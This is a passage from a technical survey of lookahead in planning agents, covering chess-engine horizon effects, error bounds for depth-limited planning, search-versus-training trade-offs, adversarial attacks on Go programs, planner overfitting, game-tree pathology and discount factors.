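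UCT was already searching deeply enough. In the level-seven trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time on positions beyond the seventh ply, some as deep as the twentieth, but missed a win much closer to the root. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why UCT did well at Go and badly at chess. Go depends on territory across the whole board and rarely ends abruptly, while a chess game can end with one attack on the king. The experiment used UCT without a neural network, so its numbers do not apply to AlphaZero, whose network can direct the search towards a refutation from the start.

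The delay has no practical upper limit. Orseau and Munos's chain of tempting early exits, described earlier, comes from *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007). That paper analyses a variant of UCT that explores more than the original. To reach a position on the best path n times, the variant must visit the position before it at least n²/D⁴ times, where D is the depth of the tree. The squaring repeats at each level, so at a depth of 20 the search needs more than 10^156,837 simulations to reach the best reward for the first time. The bound for ordinary UCT is even worse.

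This chain has no opponent, so the search misses its own best line rather than a refutation. The cause is again averaging. Coquelin and Munos proposed a much larger exploration bonus near the root, which rules out the extreme delays. But the search must then split its effort almost equally between good and bad moves for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when the better move is obvious.

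### Beating a program with slow plans

Human players learned to exploit fixed-depth programs by avoiding tactics and preparing threats that took many moves to take effect. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating CHESS 4.7 (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*). Levy described his approach as "doing nothing, but doing it very carefully" while he waited for the program to weaken its own position (The Spectator, 1978). The computer scientist Donald Michie commented that this style was ineffective against human masters but scored heavily against computers (The Spectator, 1989).

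An endgame in Berliner's thesis shows why waiting could work for a program's opponent. White can win by walking the king around the edge of the board to attack Black's pawns, but the walk is too long for a five-ply search to cover. Within five plies, the program can improve its evaluation score only by moving the king to a central square. After that, every move lowers the score slightly, so the program shuffles back and forth. A human opponent can use those wasted moves to carry out a plan.

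Blocked positions increase the human advantage because they offer few captures and plans take many moves to have any effect. Garry Kasparov reached one in 2003 against the program X3D Fritz. Black's only hope was to advance the king's-side pawns and counterattack, but The Washington Times (2003) judged that the program could not search far enough ahead to see this plan. ChessBase, which publishes chess software, reported that Fritz never found it and that Kasparov won easily.

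In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a three-minute game. Copeland explains in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* that Nakamura first locked the position and then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was ahead on material but had no way to break through. Chess rules allow a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. As that limit approached, Rybka made a serious mistake by opening the position with a pawn advance, and Nakamura won in 271 moves.

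Rybka's decision resembles the bishop sacrifice, since the program avoided a bad result in the near term by accepting a worse one later. Search depth was only part of the problem, because Rybka's leaf evaluation also overvalued rooks with no open lines, and it was very short of time.

### What remains in current engines

ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* calls it "almost impossible" to trick today's computers with the horizon effect. Friedel gave the doomed-rook position to a small engine running in a web browser, and it won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move. Engines can also beat people despite large handicaps. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Nakamura, with Rybka's help, lost a two-game match to Stockfish 5 by 1½ to ½, and he lost by the same score when Stockfish started each game a pawn down.

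These are demonstrations and short matches, and they don't measure how often an engine misjudges a position because its search stops too soon. A correct move also doesn't prove that the engine looked far enough. In *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, Friedel (2020) describes giving a 1983 computer a composed puzzle in which White must sacrifice a knight to force checkmate at the eleventh ply. After an hour and a half, the computer chose the sacrifice. A reader then moved some of the pieces and showed that the computer had not found the checkmate. It was giving up the knight to delay a black pawn's promotion, and after a full night of calculation it switched to a losing move. Modern programs solve the puzzle in a second or two.

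Some chess positions were still hard for engines in 2020. Friedel cites one in which White is far behind on material but can draw with exact play. Rybka had analysed it for 36 hours without finding the solution, and Friedel still considered it a challenge for much faster machines. Searching deeper is of limited use in such positions, because Black is still ahead on material at every leaf the search can reach. To choose correctly without searching to the end of the game, the engine needs an evaluation function that scores those leaves as draws.

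## Can a good evaluation replace a deep search?

A planner with a perfect evaluation needs to search only one move ahead. Real evaluations contain errors, but a deeper search can reduce their effect on which move the planner chooses. How much search it needs therefore depends on how large the errors are and where they occur.

### How depth limits the damage from a bad evaluation

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, give a bound for a planner that simulates H steps, adds the discounted leaf evaluation to the rewards along the way, and picks the sequence with the highest total. Its return falls short of the best policy's by at most

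2/(1 − γ^H) × [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v]

The evaluation error ε_v is the evaluation's largest error in any state. The search discounts the leaf value, and therefore its error, by γ^H. The factor of 2 is there because the evaluation can underrate the best path while overrating a worse one. The optimisation error ε_p is how far the planner's chosen sequence scores below the highest-scoring one, which the planner may miss when there are too many sequences to try. Dividing by 1 − γ^H allows for the planner making the same mistake in every new H-step plan.

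C is the cost of errors in the environment model:

C = R_max ε_m Σ tγ^t + γ^H H ε_m V_max

Here R_max is the largest reward, V_max is the largest value the evaluation can give, and ε_m is the model's largest possible error in the probability of any single-step outcome. The sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1. A prediction t steps ahead can contain t such errors, so C grows with depth while the evaluation term shrinks. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) derives a similar bound with the same trade-off (MPC, or model-predictive control, is an engineering term for receding-horizon planning).

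If γ = 0.99, ε_v = 1 and there is no model or optimisation error, the bound is 198 at H = 1, about 19 at H = 10 and about 1.2 at H = 100. These figures are correct for a planner that carries out all H steps before replanning. Sikchi and colleagues state the theorem for a planner that replans after every step, but that planner has a weaker guarantee.

| Search depth H | Bound if the planner carries out all H steps | Bound if it replans after every step |
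|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 10 | 19 | 181 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 73 |

The last column follows from the one-step case. Searching H steps ahead and taking only the first is the same as searching one step ahead with an evaluation improved by H − 1 backups. Those backups reduce the evaluation's largest error to γ^(H−1) ε_v, and the one-step bound then gives 2γ^H ε_v/(1 − γ).

Replanning can lose so much because small evaluation errors can make an agent postpone a reward forever, as with the agent described earlier that kept moving on. Suppose an agent that searches ten steps deep can take a reward of 180 now, or wait one step and face the same choice again. It earns nothing after taking the reward. The evaluation at the end of the search is 1 too low if the agent takes the reward at once, and 1 too high if it waits a step first. At γ = 0.99, taking the reward scores 179.096 and waiting scores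 179.104. The agent therefore waits, planning to take the 180 on its second move, but at every later step it makes the same calculation and waits again.

These figures are all worst-case bounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, so a bound of 198 or 181 is uninformative. The error ε_v is also the largest error over all states, including those the planner never reaches. An evaluation that overrates every state by the same large amount has a large ε_v but still ranks the leaves correctly.

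Evaluation errors can be very large in practice. TD-MPC2, an agent for simulated robot control, plans a few steps with a learned model and then relies on a learned value. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the returns its policy network earned. The estimates were too high by 15% for a one-legged hopper, 231% for a trotting dog and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 controls.

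Lin and colleagues trace much of this error to the planner. The training data comes from the planner's actions, which are better than those the policy network would choose. The agent therefore seldom visits the states the policy network would lead it to, and has little data to correct its overestimates of their value. When they trained the policy network to stay closer to the planner's recorded actions, performance improved, most clearly on the humanoid tasks.

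### What extra search is worth

In the early 1980s Joe Condon and Ken Thompson measured the value of each extra ply in chess by playing versions of their chess machine Belle against each other, changing only the search depth. The gain from one more ply fell from over 300 Elo points at the shallowest depths to little more than 100 at the deepest, around nine plies. Matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate the value of depth, because the deeper version examines everything the other does and more.

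In Monte Carlo tree search, researchers vary the number of simulations instead. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style network for 2.5 days on eight graphics cards, then measured its playing strength with different amounts of search.

| Simulations per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (the network's first choice) | 1,658 | |
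| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The last tenfold increase in search still gives the program an expected score of about 69% against itself with a tenth of the search. Each rating comes from 100 games against a version of Stockfish with a fixed search limit. A second set of matches gave somewhat different ratings but the same decline. Part of the decline may come from the larger searches, in which the program ran up to sixteen simulations at once and chose each one's path without the results of the others.

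Braun also trained a network about one-thirteenth the size to copy the first. With 100,000 simulations per move, the smaller network reached a rating of 2,873, slightly below the larger network's rating with 1,000 simulations. The better evaluation therefore raised the rating more than a hundredfold increase in search did.

In Go, the gap between playing with and without search was even wider. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, at 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it played its network's preferred move. The network alone was slightly weaker than the first AlphaGo, which had used search to beat a European champion in 2015.

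The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero on one computer-chess list.

### Paying for strength in training or in search

A developer with limited computation can use it to train a better network or to search more at each move. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved copies throughout training. On the 9×9 board, Jones tested these copies with search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

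Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, until the tree had shrunk to a single position. For example, a program that needed a tree of 480 positions would need only 32 after ten times the training. Training is done once, while the search is repeated at every move of every game.

Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training. He suggests that search can replace so much training because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's choices across all the positions it might meet. The 2024 paper *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* notes that Neumann and Gros later found similar returns to training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. Their result does not show how much training computation search can replace, and that amount could be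 different in a game with more sudden tactics than Hex.

Search can also reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. In *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor (2019) analysed an agent that starts with optimistic value estimates and corrects them as it acts. For a task of 100 steps, their upper bound on the agent's total loss while learning is eleven times lower with a ten-step search than with a one-step search. A deeper search takes more computation at each decision, in proportion to the number of states the agent could reach within the search depth.

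In MuZero, most of the benefit of search comes during training. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) compares versions of MuZero with search removed from different parts of the process. It uses eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. The table gives the median score on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the full system.

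| Where MuZero used its full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Search during training gives the policy network better moves to copy, as in AlphaZero, and also leads the agent to more useful states to learn from. By the end of training, the network has learned much of what the search found. In the final test, search helped much only in 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

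Agents also learned reasonably well when Hamrick and colleagues limited the searches used in training to two steps. This held even in Sokoban and Go, though deeper trees did better in those two games.

Search can depend heavily on a network to choose which actions to examine. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's selective search with a breadth-first one, which tries every action, and gave it an exact simulator in place of the learned model. Performance collapsed, and in Sokoban the agent did much worse than when it followed its policy network without any search. The likely cause is that the value estimates were least accurate for actions the policy network rarely chose, because training had seldom covered what follows them. The breadth-first search examined those actions anyway and picked whichever one the evaluation overrated most.

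### Tasks that need little lookahead

Many benchmark tasks may simply not demand much planning. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan proposed a way to measure this in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023). Their measure starts from a very crude planner. It tries every sequence of k actions, then acts at random from each endpoint to the end of the task, and averages the results to estimate the endpoint's value. If the planner needs m random continuations per endpoint to choose the right action, and there are A actions to choose from, the lookahead it needs is

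k + log_A m

The logarithm converts the random continuations into an equivalent number of search steps. Suppose a task has four actions, and the planner can find the best one by averaging 64 random continuations of each. The measure is then 1 + log₄ 64, or 4, because the planner uses 4 × 64 = 256 continuations, which is also the number of possible action sequences four steps long. The final figure is the lowest value over all choices of k.

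Laidlaw and colleagues built complete tables of states and actions for 155 benchmark tasks without randomness, including shortened Atari games, to calculate the best policy exactly. In many of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by looking one step ahead and assuming it would act at random from then on. Standard deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed on those tasks and fail on the others.

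An evaluation only needs to rank the available actions correctly, and random play often does that, even though its returns are usually far below a good player's. If one corridor of a maze leads to the exit and another to a pit, even a random walker does better in the first. The measure is high where random play ranks the actions wrongly, as when a long detour brings a reward only if the agent completes it. A good result on a benchmark where the measure is low is therefore weak evidence that an agent can plan.

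### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test of whether evaluation can replace search, because one strong reply can refute an otherwise attractive move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluation of a move without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games and ran Stockfish 16 for a twentieth of a second on each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion examples. The program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one.

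The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, about the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Its training still depended on search, because Stockfish did the equivalent of 8,864 days of search on a single processor to label the data. The network learned to approximate the results of that search and could do so for positions it had never seen.

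Against other programs, it was rated only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including differences between the two groups of players. They also asked chess masters to examine the games, and the masters found that the program often sacrificed material for an attack. This worked well against people, but engines could calculate a refutation. In most of its losses to other programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, it captured on h3 with a bishop and lost a piece to the reply g4.

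The program also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, however long it took, so mate in three and mate in five had the same value. The program could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. Discounting would have separated the two mates, but Ruoss and colleagues instead used Stockfish to choose the move when the top five moves all had a winning chance above 99%, so the program that played on Lichess did use some search in won positions.

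Later networks play better without search than earlier ones did. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. When the network played its preferred move, it was rated 2,374, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, and it used about one-fiftieth of the computation per move. When it scored the position after every legal move, as a one-ply search does, its rating rose to 2,466. Using the same network in Leela's search also raised Leela's rating by more than 100 points, so the better evaluation did not make search redundant.

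*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested the Chessformer network on forced checkmates of different lengths. The network had to find a winning move at every turn without search.

| Moves to checkmate | Solved by the network without search |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

A full minimax search would find all of these mates, searching nine plies for the longest. The network's decline comes partly from having to get more moves right in a row, but it also seems to have more trouble with the first move itself when the mate is further away. If the last four moves of a mate in five are about as hard as the separate mates in four, the network finds the first move only about 75% of the time, compared with about 99% for a mate in two.

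The network ranked the winning move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Miłosz and colleagues trained it further by having it play against itself without search. This raised its success rate on mate-in-four puzzles to about 81%, but its playing strength hardly changed, with a gain of at most 17 points.

A copy of the model trained on puzzles alone solved 96.8% of a large puzzle set, compared with 93.9% for the original, but its rating was 258 points lower. Puzzles nearly always contain a winning tactic, which most positions in a real game lack. A high puzzle score is therefore poor evidence that an evaluation can replace search throughout a game.

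Learned evaluations also depend on the kind of position they were trained on. Ruoss and colleagues tested a smaller, 9-million-parameter version of their network on Fischer random chess, in which the back-rank pieces start in shuffled positions but move as usual. Its rating against other programs fell from 2,054 to 1,539.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A program can play far better than any human and still misjudge a whole class of positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was running at settings strong enough to beat any human. Human amateurs could still beat the attacking program.

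In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a closed loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo's network rates the loop as safe until it is too late to save it, and the attacker wins the game by capturing it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it, without a computer's help, to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

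More search helped KataGo only partly. Even with 10 million simulations per move, far more than it would use in a normal game, it lost roughly seven games in ten. The capture takes many moves to prepare, and the network evaluates the loop as safe at every leaf before the end. The search therefore does not prioritise defending the loop unless it follows the attack almost to the capture.

An attack like this also makes the worst-case bound more relevant. In ordinary play, a program may almost never reach the states where its evaluation is most wrong. But an opponent who knows about these states can steer the game towards them, so the largest error matters more than the average one.

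Correcting the evaluation has also proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

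## Can looking further ahead make decisions worse?

With a correct model and unlimited computing time, a planner judged on its long-run results loses nothing by looking further ahead. Real planners have estimated models, imperfect evaluations and limited time, and any of these can make a longer horizon harmful.

### Planning with a model built from little data

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 4 now or follow one of ten long paths, each with a 30% chance of paying 10 on the fourth move. The agent doesn't know this rate and has tried each path twice. At least one path has almost certainly paid at least once, so the agent estimates that path's success rate at 50% or 100%. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent values that path at 4.85 or more and chooses it, although its true value is only 2.91. At γ = 0.7, even a certain 10 would be worth only 3.43, so the agent takes the 4.

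The lower discount factor gives later rewards less weight than they have in the task, but it stops the planner from acting on a lucky result. After a thousand tries of each path, all ten estimates would be close to 30%, and the planner with γ = 0.99 would also take the 4.

Jiang and colleagues analysed this problem for planners that treat an estimated model as if it were correct. They compared the planner's policy with the best policy, judging both in the true environment with the evaluation discount factor, γ_eval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss from any starting state is at most

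(γ_eval − γ) R_max / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

Here γ is the discount factor used for planning, R_max is the largest reward, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The data contain n observations of each action in each state, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ.

The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ. More data reduces only the second term, so the γ that minimises the bound rises as n grows.

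With the rewards held fixed, |Π| is the number of policies that would be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 the transitions don't matter, so if there are no ties, Π contains only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state. Raising γ can add policies to Π but never removes any. For γ close enough to 1, Π has at least |A|^(|S|−2) members. With 10 states and 2 actions, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256, out of 1,024 possible ones. Each added policy is one more that could be bad but look best because of errors in the model. This is overfitting, the same problem as when a very flexible curve follows the noise in a small sample.

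Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and γ_eval = 0.99. They built models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions and planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99. Even with 50 sequences, the best planning γ averaged less than 0.65, which is an effective horizon of under three steps, compared with 100 steps for γ_eval. The best γ rose with the amount of data in nearly all the problems.

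The averages may understate the best γ, because Jiang and colleagues chose at random when several values did equally well. But the losses also show the effect, since planning did relatively badly at γ = 0.99 when data were scarce and at γ = 0.3 when they were plentiful. A planner can choose γ by cross-validation, planning with part of the data and testing the resulting policy on the rest. This came close to the best fixed γ at every data size.

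The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) calculated it for problems of this kind in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Choosing γ by the bound would give γ = 0 until there were about 50,000 observations of each action in each state, while the largest data sets in the experiment averaged 25.

Arumugam and colleagues got a very similar benefit without shortening the horizon. They had the planner assume that it would act at random some of the time, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to quirks of the model. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data grew. So the benefit seems to come from restricting the planner's choice of policies, and a shorter horizon is only one way to do that.

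A planner with an accurate simulator can have the same problem if it runs too few simulations. Jiang and colleagues tested UCT, the Monte Carlo tree search rule described earlier, on RockSample, where a rover decides which rocks to collect. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. A deeper tree has more branches, which leaves fewer simulations to estimate the value of each one.

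### When the agent cannot see the whole state

An agent that sees only part of the state may also have less to gain from a long horizon. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states each, then merged states so that the agent could tell fewer of them apart. For each version, they found the discount factor γ above which the best policy stops changing. A higher γ cannot improve the policy, but it still exposes the planner to errors in its model.

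This threshold tended to be lower when the agent could distinguish fewer states. When all ten looked the same, γ = 0 was enough. However, the calculation assumes the merged states are always equally likely. A real agent that could not tell any states apart might still benefit from repeating an action that tends to lead to high-reward states, so the result may overstate the case for a short horizon.

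The case for myopia is stronger when actions don't affect which state comes next. A recommender system is close to this if today's suggestion doesn't change what the user will want tomorrow. It can then maximise the next reward without reducing later rewards.

Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, adding noise to the agents' readings of position and speed. Without noise, agents trained with the highest discount factor (γ) they tried, 0.98, earned the most reward. With moderate noise, agents trained with a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These agents did not search, so γ affected only their training objective. The experiment covers one task, with ten agents for each combination of noise level and γ.

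### Longer plans in a learned model

*HaM-World* (2026) tested its planner by changing the planning horizon without retraining anything. The HaM-World agent controls simulated robots and predicts the results of its actions with a learned model. It uses receding-horizon planning, normally six steps ahead, with a learned leaf evaluation.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon tested | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps |
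|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Make a two-legged robot run | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Spin an object with a robot finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

On three of the four tasks, the return was 9% to 86% lower at 20 steps than at six. Each decision also took three to five times as long.

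*HaM-World* attributes the losses to prediction errors that build up over the plan, as in the H-step bound given earlier. On the finger task, the model's squared prediction error rose from 1.4 after five steps to 11.6 after 20. But the error at 20 steps was even larger on the arm task, where the return fell by only 16%. (Each model measures error in its own learned coordinates, so the two figures may not be comparable.)

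Weaker search may also have contributed. The planner sampled the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, but a 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to choose as a six-step one. The planner was therefore less likely to find a good 20-step plan, even as judged by its own model.

### Games in which deeper search plays worse

Errors in the leaf evaluation can also make deeper search harmful, even when the planner knows the rules exactly. Nau (1983) describes a large class of artificial games in which searching deeper with minimax consistently leads to worse decisions. Don Beal discovered this independently, and it became known as game-tree pathology. The horizon effect goes away once the search is deep enough to reach the coming loss, but in a pathological game every extra ply can make decisions worse until the search reaches the end of the game.

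In a simple model of how this happens, every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. A random 61.8% of the leaves are won, and this proportion stays the same at every level of the tree. The evaluation gives the wrong result for 10% of the leaves, also chosen at random.

In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. If the evaluation misjudges either of them, the lost position looks won, so the chance of error after a one-ply search is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The error rate for won positions is only about 7%, but the average over all positions still rises from 10% to nearly 12%. Repeating the calculation gives an average error of 14% after two plies, 19% after four and 32% after eight.

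In some games of this kind, the choice of move approaches random as the search gets deeper, because all the moves receive the same backed-up value more and more often. UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, also makes worse decisions with more search in some artificial games.

Yet in popular games such as chess and checkers, programs that searched deeper almost always played better, as Zuckerman and colleagues note. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), the most common explanation is that nearby positions in real games resemble each other. A chess player who is a rook ahead will usually still be ahead after any sensible move, so winning positions cluster together.

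In the simple model, clustering reverses the result. Suppose that, after the first move, both of a player's options always lead to the same outcome. A won position now looks lost only if the evaluation misjudges both positions that follow, which has a 1% chance (0.1²) after one ply. A lost position still has an error rate of 19%, but this is also squared at the next ply. After four plies, the search misjudges fewer than 1% of positions, compared with 19% in the scattered version. Real games lie between the two, since a player's options sometimes lead to different outcomes. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a simulation in which Nau made neighbouring positions strongly dependent on each other and the pathology disappeared.

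Later research looked at several causes together. *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues, 2007) and *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) both examined the number of moves per position, the similarity of nearby positions, and granularity, which is the number of different values the evaluation can give. Pathology is most likely when there are many moves, little similarity and few possible values. With few values, many moves tie and the program has to pick among them arbitrarily.

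Nau and colleagues also tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. They found pathological positions in all three games, where looking further ahead led to worse decisions, even though deeper search helps on average.

Pathology may be a bigger problem in route finding than in two-player games. *Thinking Too Much* calls it a practical problem in route finding, whereas researchers studying two-player games had mostly tried to explain its absence. It is unclear how to prevent it. Luštrek found that, in small artificial trees, estimates of the distance to the goal prevent pathology if they never overestimate and are consistent from one state to the next. But Sadikov and Bratko found that overestimates prevented it in the eight-puzzle.

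### The cost of looking further

Even where a deeper search would improve the decision, it may take too long, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with depth.

More accurate information about the future can make planning even harder. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that is told in advance which states its next few actions will lead to. Ordinary simulated lookahead gives only the model's predictions. If a road is clear half the time, a simulated search averages over the clear and blocked cases, while an agent with transition look-ahead is told whether the road will be clear this time, as a driver might be by live traffic reports.

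Pla and colleagues proved that a planner with one step of advance knowledge can calculate the best policy for discounted problems in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With two or more steps, the task is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP. A planner with no advance knowledge can also solve these problems in polynomial time if it knows the transition probabilities.

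The difficulty is deciding when to act on what the agent has seen. In the problem used for the proof, the agent sees a set of options with random payoffs and can either commit to choosing from that set or wait to see a new one. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how good a new set could be, and finding the set with the highest expected best payoff is NP-hard.

Advance knowledge cannot make the best achievable result worse, because the agent can ignore it. The proof also concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases. Pla and colleagues leave open whether good approximations are easy to find, and suggest the difficulty may disappear when γ is low, for instance below 0.5.

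### Choosing a horizon for each state

A planner can search to different depths from different states. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how this could save computation, using a chain of states with a single reward at the far end. In each round, the planner calculates the value of its current policy, then improves the policy by searching from every state. Information about the reward moves back one state per round with a one-step search and ten states per round with a ten-step search.

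In a chain of 1,000 states with two actions, searching ten steps from every state takes about a million simulated sequences per round. Most are wasted, because only the few states just behind the last updated one can benefit from looking that far ahead. If the planner searches more than one step only from those states, it progresses just as fast with about 4,000 sequences per round.

To find such states in other problems, Rosenberg and colleagues search one step ahead and compare the result with an estimate of the best achievable value. The planner then searches deeper where the gap is largest. In a maze, this took about as much computation as the best fixed depth, and clearly less with some settings. A version with neural networks was tested on four Atari games. It learned faster than every fixed depth from 0 to 3 on two of them and matched the best fixed depth on the other two. The method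 needs an estimate of the best value before it starts. In the Atari tests, this estimate came from an agent already trained without search.

How far ahead an agent plans can also depend on how reliable its model is. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) measures how far each predicted next state is from the real one and treats this error like a reward. The agent can then learn the total error to expect over the next h steps from any state, the same way it learns a value function. When it uses the model to estimate a state's value, it combines estimates from several horizons and gives less weight to those with a larger expected error.

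Xiao and colleagues demonstrated the method in a grid of four rooms, with a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. The agent with a fixed horizon failed to learn because the model's errors corrupted its value estimates. The adaptive agent used short horizons around the fourth room and longer ones elsewhere, and learned better than both the fixed-horizon agent and an agent that used no model.

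The two methods can conflict. A poor value estimate is a reason to search deeper, while a poor model is a reason to stop sooner, and both are likely to be poor in a state the agent has rarely visited. Rosenberg and colleagues avoided this conflict in their experiments by using exact simulators.

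## How do designers set an agent's time preference?

Designers usually set an agent's time preference with a discount factor, γ, which sets how much a later reward is worth compared with an earlier one. The discount factor also keeps learning stable, but a value that suits this purpose often doesn't match the time preference the designer wants. A smaller γ can also protect a planner from errors in its model.

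### Stability against preference

The stabilising effect comes from the Bellman backup. One round of backups over all states reduces the largest error in the value estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so the error is guaranteed to shrink only when γ is below 1. Dividing the error by 100 takes up to 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and 4,603 at γ = 0.999.

The values themselves also grow. An agent that earns 1 per step on average has values of around 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. The difference between a good action and a bad one may still be only 1 or 2, which a 1% error in the larger values would easily hide. *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs* (2021) notes that learning algorithms become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.)

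For these reasons, designers often choose γ to make the algorithm work, as *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) points out. They then judge the agent by its undiscounted result, such as its final score. In one of the grid worlds that Samiei and colleagues used, an agent had 5,000 steps to collect 40 items worth 1 point each. Setting γ to 1 would match the scoring rule, but agents did best with γ at about 0.94 or 0.97 (effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps). One likely reason is that an undiscounted agent gains nothing by collecting an item sooner.

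The Atari game Skiing needs a much higher γ. The player skis downhill through a series of gates and receives the whole reward at the end, based on the time taken plus five seconds for each missed gate. A penalty that arrives 1,000 decisions after a mistake keeps 0.004% of its weight at γ = 0.99, but 90% at γ = 0.9999. In *Agent57*, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) found that an existing agent, R2D2, beat the human baseline on Skiing with γ = 0.9999. The same setting made R2D2 very unstable across the full set of Atari games and lowered its final performance.

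### Discount factors in game-playing agents

Giving half-lives in playing time makes it easier to compare agents that act at different speeds. The Atari figures below are based on an assumed rate of 15 decisions a second. OpenAI gives only the half-life for Rainbow, an earlier Atari agent, so its γ in the table is an estimate calculated from that half-life.

| Agent | γ | Half-life of a reward's weight |
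|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | about 0.99 | 4.4 seconds |
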